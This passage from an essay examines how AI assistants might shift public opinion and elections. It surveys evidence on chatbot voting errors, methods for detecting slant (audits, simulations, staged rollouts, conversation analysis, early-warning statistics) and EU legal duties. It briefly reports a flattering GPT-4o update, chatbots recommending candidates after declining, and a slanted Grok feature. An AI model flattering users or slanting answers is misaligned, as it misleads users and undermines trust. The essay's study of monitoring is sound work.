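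The essay's main explanation is that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. Political loyalties often form early in life, and campaigns struggle to get people's attention. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. A separate experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. *Don't Panic Yet* also cites an experiment that removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

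This is a strong case against the fear that AI-made propaganda would swing elections. It is less relevant to an unintended slant in an assistant, because its users are already paying attention to it. Far fewer people used assistants in 2024 than now, so the lack of a visible effect that year is also weak evidence about later elections.

Researchers at the UK's Alan Turing Institute examined more than 100 national elections held since the start of 2023 and found AI interference in 19, according to Government Technology. They found no clear sign that results differed from what the polls had led people to expect. That is reasonable evidence against a large last-minute effect, such as a fake recording released the day before a vote, but it cannot rule out a gradual shift. If an AI assistant had moved opinion by 1 point over the preceding year, the polls would have moved too, and the result would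 still have matched them. The institute published its count in May 2024, so it also doesn't cover that year's American election.

### The 2026 American midterms

Many more people had access to chatbots by the 2026 midterms. In a Pew Research Center survey earlier that year, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users said they searched for information with them, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. That is about one adult in five. The share who used a chatbot to decide how to vote was probably smaller, since the question covered information of any kind. In the British survey from 2024 described earlier, that share was at most 13 percent.

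NPR also describes a test of seven chatbots by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could make someone miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one in three answers about voting, compared with about one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers replied that they had also tested the web version and found similar results.

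When NPR's reporters posed as voters with different political views, all five chatbots they tried at first declined to recommend candidates. Four gave lists after one or two more requests, and the lists matched each invented voter's stated preferences. Such recommendations would help people vote according to views they already hold, so they would not necessarily push the whole electorate in one direction.

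Shared sources are more likely to shift the views of people using different chatbots in the same direction. In a nonprofit's test, all seven chatbots commonly cited betting markets when asked who was winning an election. If a few large bets distorted those markets, people using rival products could all get the same false impression. Campaigns have also begun writing web pages for chatbots to find and repeat.

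These findings show what chatbots told people, but not whether anyone voted differently as a result. If one voter in ten had asked a chatbot how to vote and 5.9 percent of the answers were seriously misleading, roughly six voters in a thousand would have received one. Many of them would have noticed the mistake or already known the correct date.

A factual error, such as a wrong voter registration deadline, would be easier to trace than a political slant. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Election officials know the correct dates and can count the applications that arrive late. If that number suddenly rose, they could ask the applicants where they had found the wrong date.

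## Early warning before a shift spreads: proposals, legal duties and false alarms

Election officials can trace a wrong registration deadline only after some voters have acted on it. Several proposed methods could give an earlier warning. The earliest examine only what a model writes, so they reveal little about how it affects people. Later ones observe real people, some of whom may already have changed their minds.

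| Method | When it could first warn | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of answers, and of how alike models are | Before release or on the same day | Text |
| Simulated populations | Before release | Imitated people |
| Staged release | During the rollout | Real people, with a comparison group |
| Analysis of conversations, questions about wellbeing | Once the new version is in use | Users only |
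| Statistical warning signs | Shortly before a tipping point | A whole population |

### Auditing the answers

An output audit is a repeated, standardised test of what an AI system says. It is much cheaper than a survey because a chatbot will answer as many questions as the auditor asks. An auditor needs about 1,000 independent answers from each version of a model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in slanted answers from 10 to 14 percent. A survey needs about 39,000 people in each group to detect a 1-point shift in public opinion.

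Before the 2026 midterms, NPR reported a test of seven chatbots in which 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. Across all types of question, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. A fault confined to one or two products is easier to notice, because other products give different answers. But the chatbots also shared a weakness. They generally cited less trustworthy websites than usual when asked about accusations that opponents had made against a candidate.

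Anthropic's objection to testing through its developer interface applies to many audits. Developer interfaces make tests easy to automate and repeat exactly, but the public uses products with their own system prompts, search tools and safeguards. Auditors therefore need to compare answers from the interface and the public product, as those who tested Claude did, and repeat the comparison for each product and after major updates.

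Contested opinions have no correct answers, unlike registration deadlines. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore audited X's "Explain this post" feature by checking whether Grok treated two sides alike, which didn't require them to define a neutral answer. They gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. It made three claims about a post each time, for a total of 1,170, and another AI model classified them. For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and only 4 percent opposed it. Support was an estimated 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts (95 percent interval 9 to 38). The interval is wide partly because the claims concern only 78 posts.

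They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. The guideline asking for "truthful and based insights" and for challenges to mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 points of the gap, and without it there was no statistically significant bias. They could find the cause because X had published its instructions. But equal treatment is not always the right standard, because the evidence sometimes favours one side.

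An audit can find only the problems it tests for. For example, OpenAI's review of the flattering GPT-4o update had no test for sycophancy. Tests on blank accounts also miss the effects of memory, which the Princeton team could measure because it used real people's accounts.

### Auditing how alike models are

A correlation audit measures whether different models err in the same direction. It could show that the public is vulnerable to a shared error before any harmful slant appears. Such an audit could follow the procedure that Ross and colleagues used on trading models. They asked each model for five decisions in every situation and averaged them, so that random variation would not hide similarities between the models.

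The method also relies on knowing an asset's true value, and political questions have no equivalent. Auditors could instead use the average rating from a politically balanced panel, but another panel might give a different correlation. Changes in the correlation over time would be more informative than any single figure, as long as the panel and the questions stayed the same.

The result could be combined with market shares in one index. If ρ is the average correlation between models' errors and H is the sum of the squared market shares, the public's sources are worth

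Effective number of independent sources = 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

With four equally popular assistants, H is 0.25. If ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the effective number falls from 1.6 to 1.3. Ross and colleagues found that a pair's average capability, together with whether the two models shared a provider, explained 48 to 58 percent of the variation in correlation across pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Capability was the factor that mattered, so the index could worsen with each generation of models even if no company makes a mistake. They leave open whether this happens outside finance. A high correlation is harmless when the models agree because they are right, so it justifies a closer look but does not by itself show a problem.

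### Simulated populations

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend simulating risks to institutions before they occur. A simulation can reveal faults that appear only under certain conditions. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, every order from the AI traders moved the price towards its true value when the comments they read were neutral. When all the comments claimed that the asset was overvalued, only 42 to 68 percent of orders did so, depending on the model.

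Simulations of public opinion have a weaker basis, because there is no agreed rule for how people respond. Tsirtsis and colleagues used real networks but had to make up the characteristics of the people in them. They drew each person's starting opinion from one of two bell curves, centred on 0.25 and 0.75, and chose the average stubbornness. Each user of the editing tool applied it to every post for 100 rounds. They also tried a version in which stubbornness and use of the tool changed over time. Any forecast from such a simulation depends on choices like these.

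Comparing two versions of an AI can be more reliable than forecasting the effect of either. In the simple editing model described earlier, suppose everyone starts at 0.5, and one version pulls opinions towards 0.6 while the other pulls equally strongly towards 0.7. However stubborn people are, the second version shifts their opinions twice as far. A company could therefore use a simulation to decide which version needs a trial with real people, even if it could not predict how far either would shift opinions.

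### Withholding an update at random

Companies often release updates in stages to catch technical faults. With a few changes, a staged release could also show whether an update changes what people believe:

1. Divide the population into regions or other groups that have little contact with each other.
2. Survey a random sample in each region before the release, including people who do not use the assistant.
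3. Choose half of the regions at random to receive the update, while the others keep the old version for a fixed period, such as 12 weeks.
4. Survey the same people again.
5. Subtract the average change in the regions without the update from the average change in those with it.
6. Pause or withdraw the update if the difference exceeds a limit set in advance.

As in the study of Fox News, the subtraction removes the effect of national events, which move both halves.

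Researchers need to assign whole groups because people influence each other. In the earlier example, users moved 2 points and non-users moved 1, so comparing them showed a difference of 1 point even though the population had moved 1.5 on average. Comparing whole regions would show the full 1.5 if no influence crossed the regional borders.

Some effects, such as the group decisions in Critch and Russell's story of the advice bot, would rarely occur in a test of scattered individuals. If a company tests a bot on 5 percent of its users, chosen individually at random, the chance that two particular friends of a participant are also in the test is 1 in 400. The company would almost never see three friends encourage each other to quit their jobs. Chatbot companies usually don't know who their users' friends are, so testing by school, workplace or region would be more practical than testing groups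 of friends.

Assigning regions means the experiment needs many participants. Suppose regions drift apart by chance during the trial, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and researchers survey the same 1,000 people in each region before and after. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, sampling adds an error of about 1 point to each region's measured change. Researchers would need about 32 regions in each half, or 64,000 participants in all, to detect a 1-point shift with 80 percent power. Detecting a half-point shift would require about four times as many regions.

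The internet also connects the regions, so if people in the updated half write posts that everyone reads, opinion in the other half will shift too and the difference will shrink. The comparison would not detect a slant that both versions share, because subtracting one result from the other removes it, as happened in Kalla's comparison of two chatbots. It would also miss effects that take years to appear, because it ends when the remaining regions receive the update.

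There are also ethical objections. The company would be experimenting on the opinions of people who may not have agreed to it, and would delay improvements for half of them. Urgent security fixes could not wait 12 weeks. But releasing an untested update to everyone at once also exposes people to an unknown effect, without anyone learning what that effect was.

### Analysing conversations and asking about wellbeing

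Providers can see a change in conversations before anyone else, and they can study conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system in which a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and analysts see a description of a group only if it covers conversations from enough different users.

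A provider could use such a system to track how often people ask about a policy, which way the answers lean, and what opinions people express in their first message, before the assistant has replied. If those opening opinions moved in one direction after an update, the company would have a reason to investigate, but not proof that the update caused the change, because an event in the news can also change who asks and what they think. Conversation data also leave out non-users, and the company may be reluctant to publish embarrassing results.

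Asking users directly could reveal effects that usage figures miss. The makers of the email helper in Critch and Russell's story later wished they had asked users "how are you feeling about your email today?" The wording matters because users felt that the helper was supporting them, so they might have rated it well if asked about the helper but revealed their anxiety if asked about their email.

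Such a survey could be large enough to detect small changes. If a company with 1.2 billion weekly users invited one in 10,000 of them, and 5 percent replied, it would have 6,000 answers. Two surveys of that size could reliably detect a change of about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2. But the 95 percent who did not reply might feel differently, and people who had stopped using the product would not be invited. The company would also need a comparison group of users who had not received the update, to separate the update's effect from those of a long winter or a recession.

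Critch and Russell argue that technology companies with many users should keep accounts of how they affect users' wellbeing. They see this mainly as a matter of establishing a new social contract rather than a technical problem.

### Warning signs from ecology

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed using this slowing as a warning, with examples including lakes, the climate and financial markets.

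A simple model shows what an observer would look for. Let x be the distance of average opinion from its usual level, and let φ be the fraction of that distance that remains a week later:

Next week's x = φ × this week's x + a new random disturbance

If φ is 0.5, about 3 percent of a disturbance is left after five weeks. If φ is 0.9, 59 percent is left. Each week therefore resembles the previous one more closely, and φ is also the correlation between successive weeks. Because old disturbances are still present when new ones arrive, the swings grow as well. If the disturbances have a variance of σ², the variance of x is

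σ²/(1 − φ²)

The variance is 1.33σ² when the correlation φ is 0.5 and 5.26σ² when φ is 0.9, about four times as much. An observer could notice the correlation and variance rising while the average was still close to normal.

Granovetter's threshold model shows this slowing. When the average threshold is 35 percent, with a standard deviation of 12 points, only about 5 percent of a small chance increase in participation remains after one round. About 72 percent remains when the average is 25 percent, just before the tipping point in the earlier example. If an assistant gradually lowered the average from 35 to 25 percent, the slowing would be a real warning.

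An abrupt update would give no such warning. If it lowered the average threshold from 35 to 24 in one day, the population would pass the tipping point without spending any time near it. In the weeks before the update, recovery would still be rapid and swings small, because nothing would have changed yet. The method therefore works better for slow drift than for the sudden changes that central control of a model makes possible.

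*Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning* (Hastings and Wysham, 2010) showed that some ecological models change abruptly without the expected signals. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) criticised looking for signals in the records of systems already known to have collapsed. In simulations of systems that changed state purely by chance, common indicators gave too many false alarms in the records leading up to the change. Finding a signal before a known collapse is therefore weak evidence that the signal can predict the next one.

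Sampling error in polls would also make the signal harder to detect. Suppose that σ is 0.5 points and a weekly poll samples 1,000 people, which adds a sampling variance of 2.5. When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of opinion itself rises about fourfold, but the variance of the published figures rises by only about a third, from 2.8 to 3.8. The week-to-week correlation of those figures rises from 0.06 to 0.31. With a year of polls, chance alone typically moves that correlation by about 0.14, so even a large change in φ could be hard to recognise.

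### How many alarms would be real

Any of these methods will sometimes raise an alarm about a harmless update. Suppose 1 update in 50 causes a real shift, and a monitor catches 80 percent of those but raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 updates, 20 cause a shift and the monitor catches 16. It also raises 49 false alarms among the 980 harmless updates. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about a quarter, are real.

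The 1 in 50 figure is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. The same monitor would perform very differently if the rate were higher or lower.

| Updates that cause a real shift | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% |
| 1 in 500 | 3% |

Monitoring many subjects makes false alarms more frequent. If a company checks 20 independent subjects after each update, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, a harmless update has a 64 percent chance of setting off at least one.

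A second check of the same quality would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Requiring both checks to flag a shift would leave about 13 real alarms and two or three false ones in the example, so 84 percent would be real, but the two together would miss 7 of the 20 real shifts instead of 4. If both checks used the same AI model to judge slant, they might make the same mistakes, and the second would add little.

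A monitor whose alarms are usually false can still be worth having if responding to them does little harm. If a quarter of alarms are real, pausing a rollout makes sense when the harm it prevents in a real case is more than about four times the harm a pause causes. Withdrawing a product or accusing a company of manipulating the public would require much stronger evidence.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

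Two European Union laws could require companies to look for a shared shift. The AI Act applies to AI models, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online services such as social networks and search engines.

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

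The definition could cover some effects on opinion. Recital 110, in the explanatory preamble to the European Union's AI Act, mentions negative effects on democratic processes and notes that systemic risks increase with a model's reach. But Hacker and colleagues think the definition is too narrow, because manipulation, discrimination and large-scale errors can arise in many models, not only the most advanced. A slant in an older model with 500 million users might matter more than one in a new model that few people use.

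Companies can show how they comply by signing a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory must consider, including "harmful manipulation", which it describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The words "strategic" and "targeting" fit a propaganda campaign much better than an unplanned slant or a side effect of training AI to win approval.

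Signatories must also look for risks beyond those four, and the code's examples include risks to democratic processes, public mental health and freedom of information. It treats the number of users, the speed of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it as relevant. A company that took this broader duty seriously could include correlated effects. The code also mentions adequate sample sizes and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation. But it leaves companies considerable discretion, and EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* criticises it as too vague about threats to democracy. The signatories are still discussing what the manipulation risk covers. Their taskforce has met to discuss identifying manipulation scenarios and forecasting future risks, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

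### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT, or at least its search function, now falls under the strictest part of the DSA. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT search, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

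The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the company until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing. An outside auditor must check its compliance every year, and violations can lead to fines of up to 6 percent of global annual revenue.

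It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission will be able to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare the case to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. They see an argument that the chat function is still a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The answer will matter for public opinion because someone who asks for advice or help with a draft may never trigger a search.

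The law also lets researchers vetted by the authorities request data from the company to study systemic risks and check whether its countermeasures work. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites. A similar request to OpenAI might cover when each country received an update and how answers changed. Researchers could combine these data with opinion surveys. Unvetted researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on the service. Such data are less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private.

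### Whether the rules reach shifts in opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the slanted editing they measured is problematic but legal, and they doubt that either law would stop it. The AI Act places strict duties on systems intended to influence elections or voting, but a tool for improving posts isn't intended to do that. The act's rules on labelling AI-generated text mostly cover material published to inform people on matters of public interest, and would rarely apply to platforms. A slanted edit may also contain nothing false or illegal, so judges might not treat it as a systemic risk under either law.

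They accept that the laws might apply if further research showed that the slant changes opinions or votes. Regulators could then end up waiting for proof while researchers wait for the data they need to provide it. But both laws refer to foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, which suggests that a company should assess a plausible risk before anyone has proved the damage. The DSA's right to data could also help researchers get what they need. Courts and regulators have not yet settled how much evidence makes an effect on opinion foreseeable.

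Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because it does not limit such risk to the most advanced models. They also report criticism that the DSA lacks a core definition of systemic risk, so companies and regulators must negotiate what qualifies. Two experts may study the same service with different methods and reach incompatible conclusions about its risks.

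Enforcement is also uncertain. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that all platforms had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' access to data. But the Commission does impose fines under the DSA, which total 870 million euros according to Search Engine Journal, including 550 million for the shopping site AliExpress. None of this directly protects the large majority of ChatGPT's users, who are outside the EU.

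### An oversight body and its dangers

Critch and Russell want public oversight to go beyond checking one company at a time. They compare algorithms to food and drugs, which the US Food and Drug Administration tests and classifies because individual consumers cannot detect slow harm. They also call for one or more institutions that can observe how computing and communications systems interact worldwide. Such an institution could notice a harmful pattern that no single company caused or could see. They leave open whether it should report to the public, governments, an international organisation or a professional body.

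The comparison with drugs is helpful but incomplete. A drug regulator can require a trial in which some patients do not receive the drug. Without a similar power over releases, an AI regulator would have to infer effects after everyone had been exposed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues find that existing frameworks offer only limited tools for assessing combined effects, including those of many institutions relying on the same models.

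A body that could detect shifts in public opinion would also be useful to a government that wanted to control what people think. Records of what people ask a chatbot could reveal dissent, illness or plans to protest. Even summaries without names could show which towns were turning against the government.

The power to correct a slant in AI models can also be used to introduce one. Governments already try to influence the output of AI models. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require output to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A government could call any unwelcome shift in public opinion an AI-driven distortion and demand that companies reverse it.

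Some designs would reduce this danger. Auditors can test a model's answers without collecting anything about its users. Surveys can rely on volunteers and publish only totals. The body that measures effects could be separate from any authority that orders changes, and several independent groups could repeat its work. Even with these measures, someone would still have to judge which shifts are harmful, because a monitor would register the same kind of movement whether an assistant had corrected a common mistake or spread one.

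### Acting early or late

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when AI develops faster than evidence about its risks. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have occurred.

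The earlier example of a tipping point shows how far a shift can spread while an observer waits for proof. Suppose the observer became suspicious in round 10, when 11 percent were taking part, and needed four rounds to confirm it. By then, participation would have reached 82 percent. Acting on every suspicion would also do harm, since three out of four alarms in the monitoring example were false. People would lose useful improvements and would probably start to ignore the warnings.

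The choice is easier when the first response is small and reversible. After an alarm, a provider could pause an update's rollout to new regions and run a different kind of test in the meantime. The delay would produce evidence, because the regions still using the old version would serve as a comparison group.

That option exists only while the provider controls the model. Developers of models that people download and run offline have to rely on audits, simulations and small trials before release.
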